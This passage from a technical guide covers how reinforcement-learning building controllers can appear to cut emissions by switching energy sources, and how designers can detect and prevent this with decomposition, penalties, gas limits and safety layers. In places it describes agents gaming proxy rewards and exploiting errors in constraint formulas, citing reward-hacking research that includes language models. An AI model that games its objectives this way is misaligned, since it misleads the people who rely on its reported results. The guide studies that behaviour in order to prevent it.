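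A breakdown by source can also mislead when a source is missing from it. The simulated Greek office block described earlier has an oil boiler but no reading for oil. A controller that moved heating from electricity to oil there would appear to be saving energy. Other emissions, such as methane leaking from pipelines or refrigerant leaking from a chiller, have no meter.

### Match the weather and the comfort

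A comparison with last month's bills can make a controller that saves energy look like one that switches energy sources. Suppose the controller uses 95 kWh of electricity and 70 kWh of gas a day during a cold week. If the baseline used 100 kWh of electricity and 50 kWh of gas a day last month, when the weather was milder, the controller seems to have replaced electricity with gas. But if the baseline uses 114 kWh of electricity and 70 kWh of gas on equally cold days, the controller has cut electricity use by a sixth without changing gas use.

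In a simulator, designers can solve this by replaying the same weather for every policy, as Goldfeder and colleagues did in their 2025 follow-up. A real building can run only one policy at a time, so designers can alternate policies week by week, or compare each test day with past days of similar weather and occupancy. TensorFlow's *Smart Buildings Dataset* page lists about 543,000 records for the Californian office between 2019 and 2024. At one record every five minutes, that is more than five years of baseline days.

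Matching whole days works better than matching hours because a building stores heat. A test that ended at six in the evening would count the gas saved by turning off the boiler at four, but not the extra gas needed to reheat the building the next morning. As with the hybrid car's battery, the test should start and end with the same amount of stored energy, or the designer should count the energy needed to make up the difference. The same precaution accounts for the delayed rise in fan power after a controller lowers the hot water temperature.

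Designers should also check that comfort is the same in the cases they compare. If it is 5°C outside, letting the rooms cool from 21 to 20°C cuts their heat loss by about 6%. That could offset a 6% rise in gas use from switching, leaving the gas line unchanged. The comfort penalty in the office-building reward is zero throughout the allowed temperature range, so it is the same at both temperatures if both are within that range. The designer should therefore compare the room temperatures themselves.

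In a simulated cooling study by Goldfeder and colleagues, the controller stayed off in the early morning and then kept the room close to the upper comfort limit. This cut air-side energy use by over 64% while keeping the room within the comfort range. The saving is real, though part of it came from a warmer room.

An energy comparison alone can also miss a benefit. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a trial by Silvestri and colleagues in a real building, where a learned controller improved temperature control by 68% over two months compared with the best rule-based controller, without using more energy.

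### Split the change into parts

Once the comparison is fair, index decomposition can divide a change in emissions into the parts due to lower energy use, a different mix of energy sources and changed emission factors. Ang (2015), in *LMDI decomposition approach*, traces the technique to studies of industrial electricity use in the early 1980s. The most relevant version here is the logarithmic mean Divisia index (LMDI). *The LMDI approach to decomposition analysis* (2005) describes it as the preferred method in an earlier comparison by Ang.

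Write total emissions as

$$T = \sum_i Q\,S_i\,f_i$$

where $Q$ is all the energy used, $S_i$ is the share from source $i$ and $f_i$ is its emission factor. Let $T_i$ be the emissions from source $i$, and let a prime mark the values under the new controller. The method gives each source a weight, the logarithmic mean of its old and new emissions:

$$L_i = \frac{T_i' - T_i}{\ln T_i' - \ln T_i}$$

If a source's emissions don't change, its weight is simply $T_i$. The three effects are then

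$$\Delta_{energy} = \sum_i L_i \ln\frac{Q'}{Q}, \qquad \Delta_{mix} = \sum_i L_i \ln\frac{S_i'}{S_i}, \qquad \Delta_{factor} = \sum_i L_i \ln\frac{f_i'}{f_i}$$

For each source, the three logarithms add up to $\ln(T_i'/T_i)$, which cancels the denominator of $L_i$. The effects therefore add up exactly to the change in emissions.

For the switcher, emissions from electricity fall from 40 to 28 kg, which gives a weight of 33.6. Emissions from gas rise from 9 to 14.4 kg, which gives a weight of 11.5. Total energy is still 150 kWh, so the energy effect is zero. The mix effect is

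$$33.6 \times \ln 0.7 + 11.5 \times \ln 1.6 = -12.0 + 5.4 = -6.6 \text{ kg}$$

For the saver, the weights are 36.6 and 9, and total energy falls by 11%. The energy effect is $45.6 \times \ln 0.89$, or −5.3 kg.

| | Less energy (kg) | Different mix (kg) | Changed factors (kg) | Total change (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switcher | 0.0 | −6.6 | 0.0 | −6.6 |
| Saver | −5.3 | −1.3 | 0.0 | −6.6 |
| Switcher, if the grid also falls from 0.40 to 0.36 | 0.0 | −6.0 | −3.4 | −9.4 |

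The last row shows why the factors need their own column. An owner who compared this year's total with last year's would credit the controller with a 9.4 kg reduction, over a third of which came from a cleaner grid.

A weakness of the method is that saving alone can produce a mix effect. The saver has a mix effect of −1.3 kg although it burned no extra gas, because using less electricity raised gas's share of the remaining energy. A mix effect is therefore only a reason to check how much of each energy source was used, and it proves a switch only if one of those amounts has risen.

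Heat pumps cause a bigger problem. Suppose a controller moves 27 kWh of heat from a 90% efficient boiler to a heat pump with a COP of 3, replacing 30 kWh of the baseline's gas with 9 kWh of electricity. This is purely a switch, since the building gets the same heat. Emissions fall by 1.8 kg, but the decomposition splits this into a 7.2 kg reduction from using less energy and a 5.4 kg increase from a dirtier mix.

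This problem doesn't arise in power-sector studies such as *Unprecedented decarbonization of China's power system in the post-COVID era* (2021) and *De-carbonization of global energy use during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021). They apply the formula to electricity generation, where a kilowatt-hour from coal does the same job as one from wind. But a kilowatt-hour of gas provides much less heat than a kilowatt-hour of electricity used in a heat pump. A designer with heat meters can avoid the problem by applying the formula to the heat each machine delivers, using emissions per unit of heat instead of emission factors.

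### Score the same policy with other factors

Once designers know how much energy came from each source, they can recalculate total emissions with a different emission factor without running the controller again. This is most useful for the grid factor, because average and marginal estimates for the same hour can differ widely.

Total emissions are $100f_e + 9$ kg for the baseline, $70f_e + 14.4$ kg for the switcher and $83.5f_e + 9$ kg for the saver. The saver emits less than the baseline at any $f_e$ above zero. The switcher emits less than the baseline only when $f_e$ is above 0.18, because it replaces electricity with gas one for one. Above 0.40, the switcher also emits less than the saver. At 0.60 it emits 56.4 kg and the saver emits 59.1 kg, so on a very dirty grid an owner who cares only about emissions should prefer the switcher.

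For real controllers, designers need to do this calculation hour by hour. If the switcher saves electricity mainly in the evening, the evening factors matter most, and a daily average could give the wrong sign for the change in emissions. The office building code makes this easy to test for electricity because users can replace its list of hourly emission factors. The gas model accepts a list of prices but has no such setting for emissions, so testing a higher factor for leaked methane would require substituting a modified gas model.

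Re-scoring shows how one fixed policy would perform if the factor were different, but not what a controller trained with that factor would have done. A controller trained at 0.15 might never have made the switch, so a poor result at 0.15 is a reason to retrain the controller and doesn't necessarily mean that the objective is faulty.

### Retrain without cost or without carbon

Designers can't tell from re-scoring why an agent switched. If its reward includes both cost and carbon, they can retrain it once without the cost term and once without the carbon term, as suggested earlier for the office building, and see whether gas use still rises. Each term can be removed by changing its weight, which is an ordinary setting in the code.

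The most puzzling result would be a controller that switches energy source under the full reward but not when trained on cost alone or carbon alone. Leaving comfort aside, any switch that improves the full reward should also improve cost or carbon, because the full reward's break-even ratio lies between the ratios for those two. The likely explanations would be chance in training or a change in the balance between comfort and the other terms.

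With weights of 0.5 for comfort, 0.2 for cost and 0.3 for carbon, removing the cost term makes comfort relatively more important, and the agent may burn more gas just to keep rooms closer to their setpoints. The designer can raise the carbon weight until comfort matches the original agent's, then compare the two agents' gas use.

Most of the computing is needed because training results vary by chance. If gas use typically varied by 5% between otherwise identical agents, a designer would need about 16 agents per setting for a good chance of detecting a 5% difference. Three settings would take 48 agents. At six days each on one processor, like the original agents, that is 288 processor-days. Goldfeder and colleagues used nearly five times as much, 200 processors for a week, to calibrate the simulated building.

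### Turn the policy into readable rules

A learned policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell by reading it whether it switches energy sources. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) argues that this opacity makes it harder to notice and correct an agent that pursues the wrong goal. One remedy is to extract a simpler policy that behaves similarly.

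Goldfeder and Sipple proposed a way to do this for buildings in a second 2024 paper, *Reducing carbon emissions at scale*. They start with a weather forecast for, say, the next week and use a neural network to predict how the building will respond. They train an agent on those predictions, record what it does over the week and average its settings over fixed blocks of time. The building then runs on the resulting timetable of setpoints instead of the agent.

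According to the 2025 follow-up by Goldfeder and colleagues, that paper gave no figures comparing the timetable with the building's existing controls. The follow-up tested the averaging step in the physics-based simulator. Besides the weekly average described earlier, the team averaged one agent's settings over blocks of two, four and eight hours, on four fortnights from August to November. Averaging over these blocks reduced the reward only slightly, by much less than the gap between the agent and the baseline. The team ran each timetable on the fortnight it came from, so the test didn't include errors in the weather forecast.

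If the agent chooses setpoints for eight-hour blocks instead of every quarter-hour, a fortnight's schedule has 42 pairs of setpoints instead of 1,344, few enough for a designer to compare with the old schedule. Hotter water and cooler supply air than in the old schedule would suggest that the agent had moved heating from electricity to gas, but hotter water can also save fan power. To check, the designer can run the old schedule with only the new water settings, then with only the new air settings, and record gas and electricity use each time.

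A decision tree can show how a policy responds to the weather, which a timetable doesn't. Razzano, Brandi and colleagues (2025), in *Rule extraction from deep reinforcement learning controller and comparative analysis*, trained three trees to imitate a learned controller for a simulated building's central air handler. One tree set the water temperature, one the chiller valve and one the damper that admits outside air. With the trees in control, electricity use was only 3% higher than with the original controller, and energy use was lower than with two standard industry control sequences.

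Under a rule of this kind, the controller might raise the water temperature whenever it is below freezing outside and after five o'clock. An engineer who read the rule would know when to look for extra gas use.

Extracted rules can perform about as well as the original controller but behave differently. Razzano and colleagues describe an earlier study of smart windows in which extracted rules performed within about 1% of the original controller but matched its control signal only 60 to 65% of the time. In another study, covering 27 rooms, the original controller saved 18% in the heating season and the extracted rules saved 33%. Rules that differ this much from the original could also use a different mix of energy sources, so the designer should compare gas and electricity use under both before relying on the rules to explain the original. Goldfeder and colleagues don't report that comparison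 for their timetables.

The model used to train the agent can also be wrong about cause and effect. Goldfeder and Sipple's timetable method uses an LSTM, a type of neural network. In later tests on a different building, Goldfeder and colleagues found that an LSTM predicted higher room temperatures when they increased the cooling. An agent trained on such a model could learn a switch that works only in the model, and the extracted timetable would include that switch.

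### Test the weather in which a switch would start

All these checks can miss a switch that happens only in weather the test didn't include. Suppose a building has a gas boiler that emits 0.20 kg per kilowatt-hour of heat, and a heat pump whose COP is 3 at 10°C and falls by 0.05 for each degree below that. If the grid emits 0.45 kg per kilowatt-hour, the two emit the same amount per unit of heat when the COP is 2.25, which happens at −5°C. A controller that minimises emissions uses no gas above that temperature and only gas below it, as far as the boiler's capacity allows. A month of tests in which the temperature never fell below −4°C would show no switching.

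Testing a controller under varied conditions helps designers tell switching from saving. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a study by Brandi and colleagues in which a trained agent saved between 5% and 12% of heating energy across four scenarios with different weather, occupancy and temperature requirements. Goldfeder and colleagues have since compared control policies on 18 computer-generated buildings in six weather scenarios. Tests like these could reveal weather-dependent switches if the researchers recorded gas and electricity separately in each scenario.

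Readable rules can also help, because an engineer can inspect the branch for very cold weather before any cold weather arrives. *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (2024) extracts decision trees for heating and cooling and checks them against a criterion designed for such controllers. But its extraction method samples situations according to historical data, so if the building has seldom had a severe cold spell, the branch for one may rest on very few examples.

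A designer who knows the equipment can instead calculate the temperature at which switching should begin and test on both sides of it. That temperature depends on the grid's emissions as well as the heat pump. In the example, it is −10°C when the grid emits 0.40 kg per kilowatt-hour and 0°C when it emits 0.50. The tests therefore need to combine cold weather with a dirty grid, since a freezing night with plenty of wind power might not trigger the switch.

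## How can designers prevent unwanted switching?

Designers can prevent most unwanted switching by counting emissions correctly and, if they still object to a switch, penalising or limiting use of the energy source they want to avoid. A penalty or limit requires the designer to name that source. Other methods keep the controller close to the old controls or penalise changes in general. These need less input from the designer, but they can also block changes the designer would welcome.

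### Correct the total

Some controllers switch because an emission factor is wrong. In the earlier swap of 30 kWh more gas for 20 kWh less electricity, correcting the grid factor from 0.40 to 0.20 kg per kilowatt-hour means that switching no longer lowers the calculated emissions. Widening the counting boundary has the same effect. Once the total includes carbon from cleared forests, burning that wood in a plant's boiler no longer counts as zero-emission heat.

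The cost is continuing work, because grid factors change every year and the added figures, such as those for leaked methane, are often uncertain.

Better accounting does not prevent a switch that really lowers emissions. At eastern Wisconsin's factor of 0.639, the same swap saves 7.4 kg, but an owner who has promised to stop burning gas would still object to it. The designer could raise the gas factor until the switch disappeared, but the reported total would then no longer measure emissions. A separate penalty gives the controller the same incentive and keeps the total accurate.

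### Penalise each unit of gas

With a penalty of $\mu$ on each kilowatt-hour of gas, the controller minimises

$$T + \mu\,q_g$$

A switch to gas stops paying when

$$\mu > f_e\,\frac{|\Delta q_e|}{\Delta q_g} - f_g$$

For the 30-for-20 swap at a grid factor of 0.40, the penalty must exceed about 0.087 kg per kilowatt-hour, which is the 2.6 kg gain divided by 30 kWh. The penalty is how much additional carbon dioxide the owner would accept to avoid burning one kilowatt-hour of gas. It has the units of an emission factor but does not represent extra emissions from the gas.

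A fixed penalty on switching suits only some conditions, like the equivalence factor for a hybrid car's battery. In eastern Wisconsin, the penalty would have to exceed 0.246 to prevent the switch. In California, no penalty is needed at the average emission factor because switching already raises emissions.

If the objective also includes cost, the penalty has to be much larger. At the prices assumed earlier, the swap saves \$3.50 as well as 2.6 kg of emissions. If the objective weights carbon at \$100 per tonne, the total gain is worth \$3.76, or 12.5 cents per kilowatt-hour of gas. That is equivalent to a penalty of 1.25 kg per kilowatt-hour, more than fourteen times the figure for carbon alone.

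A penalty on gas can also cause the opposite switch, from gas to electricity. With a penalty of 0.10 kg per kilowatt-hour, the controller counts gas as emitting 0.28 kg per kilowatt-hour, and heat from a 90% efficient boiler as emitting 0.31 kg. If grid electricity emits 0.30 kg per kilowatt-hour, the controller then favours a resistance heater. The boiler's heat actually emits 0.20 kg, so each kilowatt-hour of heat that moves to the resistance heater adds 0.10 kg of emissions. An owner who is phasing out gas might accept this, but one who only wanted to stop gas use from rising would not.

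That second owner can penalise only the gas above what the old schedule would have burned:

$$T + \mu\,\max(0,\; q_g - q_g^{old})$$

In a simulator, the designer can calculate $q_g^{old}$ by running the old schedule under the same weather conditions. In a real building, it has to be predicted, and any error changes which gas use the objective penalises.

In the office-building reward, the designer should subtract the penalty separately instead of raising the gas factor inside the carbon term. That term divides emissions by their maximum, so a higher gas factor would also raise the maximum and weaken the incentive to save electricity.

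### Limit gas use

A designer who knows how much gas is acceptable can write that amount into the problem:

$$\min_\pi\; T(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(\pi) \le B$$

Here $G(\pi)$ is the gas that policy $\pi$ uses and $B$ is the limit. The usual method adds a multiplier $\mu \ge 0$ and minimises

$$T(\pi) + \mu\,\big(G(\pi) - B\big)$$

For any fixed $\mu$ this is the gas penalty again, because $\mu B$ is a constant. The difference is that the designer chooses the limit and the algorithm finds the multiplier. At the solution, the multiplier equals the carbon saving forgone per unit of limit:

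$$\mu = -\frac{dT^*}{dB}$$

where $T^*(B)$ is the lowest total that the limit allows.

Suppose a building's equipment can burn up to 30 kWh of extra gas a day, and each extra kWh of gas saves two-thirds of a kWh of electricity. One designer sets a penalty of 0.10 kg per kWh of extra gas, and another limits extra gas to 10 kWh a day.

| Grid factor (kg/kWh) | Carbon saved per kWh of extra gas (kg) | Extra gas with the penalty (kWh) | Extra gas with the limit (kWh) | Multiplier (kg/kWh) |
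|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.047 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.020 | 0 | 10 | 0.020 |
| 0.40 | 0.087 | 0 | 10 | 0.087 |
| 0.50 | 0.153 | 30 | 10 | 0.153 |

The penalty prevents switching until the grid becomes dirty enough, then fails completely. The limit restricts switching every day, but it allows some on days when the carbon saving is tiny.

A learning controller can find the multiplier by trial and error. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the procedure for underwater robots with a limited power supply. The multiplier rises when the robot's average power exceeds its budget and falls when the robot stays within it. For gas, a simple version of the update is

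$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \mu + \eta\,(G - B)\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment.

The updates to $\mu$ can fail to settle. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.001 on the day with a grid factor of 0.40. While $\mu$ is below 0.087, the best policy burns all 30 kWh of extra gas, so $\mu$ rises by 0.02 at each update. When $\mu$ reaches 0.10, the best policy burns no extra gas, and $\mu$ falls to 0.09 and then 0.08. The best policy then burns 30 kWh again, and the cycle repeats. Average extra gas use equals the 10 kWh limit, but no policy in the cycle uses that amount. A designer who stopped training on the 30 kWh policy would deploy a controller that burned three times the limit.

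A factory simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* shows the same need for mixing. The factory chooses how much to produce and whether to use dirty or clean energy. Dirty energy emits 3 tons of carbon dioxide per unit and clean energy emits 0.5 tons. Clean energy costs 3 more per unit, so it becomes the better choice once the multiplier, the penalty per ton, exceeds 1.2. In one situation, the exact solution under a carbon budget chooses at random between the two sources, while the learned policy always picks the same one there. Without the budget, the learner earned 257.8 but emitted more than the budget would allow. With a multiplier, it met the budget and earned 178.4, about 31% less.

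### What period does the limit cover?

A yearly gas limit is harder to impose than a limit on boiler power, because many learning algorithms give little weight to the distant future. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) trained controllers with multipliers to keep a simulated house comfortable in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*. Their method discounts future violations by a factor of 0.99 for every 15-minute step, so a violation a day ahead counts for only 38% as much as one now. Discounting is reasonable for comfort, but under a yearly gas limit a kilowatt-hour of gas burned in March should count as much as one burned in January.

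Alternatively, designers can tell the agent how much of its budget remains. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of power-system tasks for testing learning controllers, includes a method that does this for each limit separately. An agent with this information could save gas in January in case February is cold.

Averages can also hide violations. If a building burns 80 MWh of gas in a mild winter and 120 MWh in a cold one, and the two are equally common, its average use meets a limit of 100 MWh even though it exceeds that limit in about half of all years. A designer who must meet a yearly cap needs to limit each year's total, not only the average across simulated years.

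Some limits are impossible to meet. In the study by Liebeskind and colleagues, the house has no cooling and can start a test outside the comfortable range, so no controller can satisfy the comfort bounds at every step. The researchers therefore gave violations a very large but finite weight. A gas limit can cause the same problem in a building whose only heater is a gas boiler, and the designer must then decide whether the controller should exceed the limit or let the room get too cold.

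In their tests on an all-electric house with a heat pump, treating comfort as a constraint instead of a weighted penalty changed energy use by 7% to 33%, whereas three control algorithms differed by at most 2% when all used the largest weight tested. The constrained controllers used more energy and kept the house comfortable more of the time. They behaved much like controllers with a very large penalty, as the theory predicts.

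### Fresh air as a penalty or a limit

Goldfeder and colleagues faced a similar choice about air quality, which their office-building reward leaves out. Their agent doesn't set the outside-air damper directly, but the damper's position depends on the supply-air temperature, which the agent does set. They propose two ways to protect fresh air, both based on an American ventilation standard whose minimum airflow is

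$$V_{min} = R_p P_z + R_a A_z$$

For offices, $R_p$ is 5 cubic feet of outside air per minute for each person, and $R_a$ is 0.06 cubic feet per minute for each square foot of floor area. With 400 people inside, the building would need about 7,600 cubic feet per minute.

Their first proposal adds a term to the reward:

$$R(V) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda(V - V_{min})}}$$

This term is close to 1 when airflow is well above the minimum, exactly 0.5 at the minimum and close to 0 well below it. They suggest a value between 1 and 10 for $\lambda$, which sets how steep the change is. If $V$ is in cubic feet per minute, even a $\lambda$ of 1 makes the change almost a step. A shortfall of 10 out of 7,600 removes nearly all of the term's reward, so any further shortfall makes almost no difference. If an agent gained overall by breaking the standard slightly, the term would do little to stop it from cutting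 ventilation much further. A penalty that keeps growing with the shortfall would avoid this.

The other proposal does not change training and enforces the minimum only when the controller runs the building. If measured airflow drops too low, the damper opens, whatever the agent does. This protects the occupants even if the designer chose poor reward weights. But the agent trained without that rule, so on a cold day the extra air needs heating that the agent did not plan for. The smart-buildings competition avoids this mismatch by including its ventilation minimums in the simulator. Goldfeder and colleagues also mention imposing a constraint during training, but they report no results for any of these options.

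Imposing a limit only at deployment is riskier for gas than for ventilation, because opening a damper supplies the missing air, while shutting off a boiler removes heat that the agent's control strategy relies on. A designer who caps gas only at deployment needs an electric heater that can take over, and should test the capped controller in the simulator first.

### Safe control of a plant with gas and electricity

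*Techno-Economic Modeling and Safe Operational Optimization* (2024) sorts safe reinforcement learning into fixed penalties, adjustable multipliers, and methods that replace an unsafe action before the equipment carries it out. *Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions* (Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues, 2022) tested action replacement on a simulated plant with a gas boiler, a heat pump, a combined heat and power unit, solar panels, a wind turbine and two kinds of storage.

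The agent minimised energy cost and a penalty for heat supply that didn't match demand. A separate program checked whether each action would keep heat production close enough to demand. When an action failed, one version of the program substituted the nearest safe action, another used a simple hand-written rule, and a third made the agent choose again. The team trained each version on 15 years' worth of simulated steps.

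| What happens to an unsafe action | Score before training | Score after training | Heat mismatch after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant carries it out | 35.5% | 100.0% | 21.0% |
| The nearest safe action replaces it | 77.8% | 104.0% | 10.4% |
| A hand-written rule replaces it | 94.6% | 102.9% | 10.1% |
| The agent chooses again | 82.8% | 98.2% | 10.0% |

(Scores are relative to the trained agent without safety checks, and mismatch is relative to total heat demand.)

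The checks halved the mismatch with little or no loss in score. However, they constrain heat but not fuel, and the simulated gas supply is unlimited. The hand-written rule runs the combined heat and power unit first and the boiler second, both on gas, and never uses the heat pump. If a designer added a gas limit but kept this rule as the fallback, every violation of the limit would trigger a policy that burned only gas, so the fallback would also have to respect the limit.

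A follow-up by Ceusters, Putratama and colleagues (2023), *An adaptive safety layer with hard constraints for safe reinforcement learning*, found that trained agents push the plant to the edge of its limits and exploit errors in the formulas that define them. The errors were largest for the heat pump and the heat store, at around 4% of their range. Letting the program correct its formulas from experience raised the score from 103.2% to 104.9%. It also increased the time per decision from about a quarter of a second to two seconds, which is negligible when decisions are 15 minutes apart. Satisfying the heat constraint did not prevent source switching, as the best agent ran the heat pump when electricity was cheap and the gas-burning unit when it was expensive.

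An agent can exploit a gas limit in the same kind of way. If the software underestimates gas use at high water temperatures, an agent near its limit will gain by running the water hot. Basing the limit on gas meter readings removes that incentive.

*STEMS* (2025), a control method for groups of buildings, also substitutes the nearest safe action, for example to keep batteries within a safe range of charge. Its mathematical guarantee holds only when a safe action exists. This approach suits a cap on the boiler's power at each moment better than a limit on the yearly total, because burning one more kilowatt-hour almost never breaks a yearly limit until the budget is nearly gone.

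None of these studies caps one energy source to stop a controller from switching to it. They show that the methods work on energy equipment, which makes a gas limit look practical, but how much it would increase carbon emissions or reduce comfort is still untested.

### Stay close to the old controls

Laidlaw and colleagues object that constrained reinforcement learning only moves the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing constraints and weights. This objection is weak for gas use, because an owner can list it as a constraint and meter it, but stronger for harms that nobody thought to list.

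Their own method penalises a controller for behaving differently from the base policy, which in a building would be the old schedule. They compare how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, which they call its occupancy measure. The penalty uses the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' measures. In the simplest case, where the boiler either runs at full power or doesn't, it is

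$$\chi^2 = \frac{(p-b)^2}{b\,(1-b)}$$

where $b$ is the share of hours at full power under the old schedule and $p$ the share under the new controller. If the old schedule ran the boiler at full power in 10% of hours, raising that to 20% gives a divergence of 0.11 and raising it to 40% gives 1.0. The weaker the correlation between the proxy and the true goal, the more weight the penalty needs.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin dosing, and in the training of a language model. In all four, optimising the proxy alone lowered the true reward below the base policy's, while adding the penalty raised it above that level. A more common penalty, which compares only the actions, was hard to tune in some settings, where it either failed to stop the reward hacking or allowed little improvement.

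Their experiments include no energy system, and nobody appears to have published a test of this penalty on one. A later paper, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), builds on their definition of a proxy. The most similar practice in buildings is training agents only on historical records, which also tends to keep them near the old controls. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that this severely limits how far an agent can improve on those controls.

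The penalty's main drawback for energy control is that it treats increases and decreases in boiler use alike. If the old schedule runs the boiler at full power in 10% of hours, eliminating those hours gives a divergence of 0.11, the same as doubling them. If the old schedule uses the boiler in 90% of hours, cutting that to 10% with a new heat pump gives a divergence of 7.1, while burning gas in every hour gives only 0.11. Staying close to a gas-heavy baseline can therefore block the electrification that an owner wants most. The method makes more sense for a controller with many new settings in a building whose energy mix is already acceptable.

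### Penalise side effects

Alignment researchers have also designed penalties for side effects in general, so that a designer would not need to list them. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and others proposed in 2018, penalises an agent for making situations harder to reach than they would have been under some baseline, such as doing nothing. Its penalty is

$$d = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s} \max\big(0,\; \rho(s' \to s) - \rho(s_t \to s)\big)$$

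where $s_t$ is the current state, $s'$ is the state the baseline would have produced, and $\rho$ measures how easily the agent can get from one state to another. The sum runs over all the states in $S$. Breaking a vase adds to the penalty because no later action restores it.

Burning mains gas hardly changes what a building can do the next day, so this penalty would be close to zero. If each state included the year's gas meter reading, the penalty would count every extra unit of gas, because burning it makes lower readings unreachable. But a designer who knows to include the meter reading could penalise gas use directly.

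Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed in 2020, uses a list of auxiliary goals. It penalises an action $a$ for changing how well the agent could pursue each of them, compared with doing nothing ($\varnothing$):

$$\text{penalty} = \sum_i \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

$Q_i$ is the score the agent could expect on auxiliary goal $i$. Because of the absolute value, gains count as well as losses, so if one auxiliary goal were low gas use, the agent would be penalised for saving gas as well as for burning more. Designers also need to define "doing nothing". Switching off the heating in January would be a drastic action, so keeping the old schedule's settings would be a better choice.

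Researchers have tested these penalties mainly in small grid-based games, and apparently no one has published a test on energy control. The penalties are an indirect way to limit extra gas use, since the carbon total already counts the gas. They are better suited to preventing lasting damage, such as a controller wearing out a compressor by switching it on and off too often, provided the model includes that wear.

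### Choose weights by their results

Whichever terms a reward contains, their weights are a poor guide to what the controller will do. Nweye, Sankaranarayanan and Nagy (2023), in *MERLIN*, found a striking example when they trained agents to run home batteries in a simulation of 17 Californian houses, nearly all with working solar panels. Their reward was

$$r = p\,\big|\,w_1 C^{e_1} + w_2 G^{e_2}\,\big|$$

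where $C$ is the cost of the house's electricity and $G$ its emissions. The factor $p$ is negative. It makes the penalty larger when a house draws grid power with charge left in its battery, or exports power before the battery is full.

One study tested different reward weights and exponents on six of its houses. The selected reward put a weight of 1 on cost and 0 on emissions, yet it gave the lowest emissions of any tested. Cost was 22% lower and emissions were 13.5% lower than with no batteries.

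Cost and emissions fell together because both depend on the same purchases of grid electricity. A battery that stores solar power at midday and releases it in the evening reduces both. The tariff strengthened the incentive to do this, since weekday electricity cost 50 to 54 cents per kilowatt-hour between 4 and 9 p.m. and about 20 cents at other times. In California, solar output also fades during those evening hours, and gas-fired stations usually generate more. It is less clear why cost alone did better than a mixture. The price may have given the agents a sharper signal, and with only three runs of each combination, small differences could be chance.

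This result does not justify dropping the carbon term from other rewards, because the agents controlled only batteries and could not switch to gas. Where agents can switch, cost and carbon may conflict, as they do for the 30-for-20 swap in California. The search is still worth copying, with gas added to the measured results. Choosing weights by trial and error is already normal. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 studies that found 68 reward structures with weights chosen this way. In the house they studied, the weight on comfort affected energy use mainly between 0.05 and 0.4, so a search with widely spaced values could miss this range.

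### A procedure for designers

1. **Ask about a specific switch.** Show the owner what the controller might do, such as burning 30 kWh more gas to save 20 kWh of electricity and 2.6 kg of carbon dioxide, and ask whether that would be welcome. Ask about the reverse switch as well.
2. **Correct the total.** Do this even if a penalty or limit will follow, because wrong emission factors also make it impossible to judge what the penalty or limit costs. If the owner accepts every switch that really lowers emissions, no further remedy is needed.
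3. **Choose a limit or a penalty.** A permit or a phase-out plan supplies a number for a limit. If there is no such number, ask how much additional carbon the owner would accept to avoid a kilowatt-hour of gas, and use the answer as the penalty. If the concern is only that gas use might rise, apply it to gas above the old schedule's use.
4. **Decide what gives way.** If the limit and the room temperature conflict on a cold night, the controller needs to know which comes first. Any fallback rule must also stay within the limit.
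5. **Train several agents at several weights.** Include cold weather and a dirty grid, and choose between the agents by their gas use, electricity use, emissions and room temperatures instead of their reward. The checks that reveal a switch apply here too.
6. **Tell the owner what the limit costs.** With a multiplier of 0.087, tightening the limit by 10,000 kWh a year gives up about 870 kg of carbon savings, as long as the multiplier stays the same. An owner who finds that too much can return to step 3.
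7. **Enforce the limit with the gas meter, and review it when the grid factor changes.** For the 30-for-20 swap, the multiplier reaches zero when the factor falls to 0.27. Below that, a controller that minimises carbon avoids the swap without any limit, but one that also counts cost may still need it.
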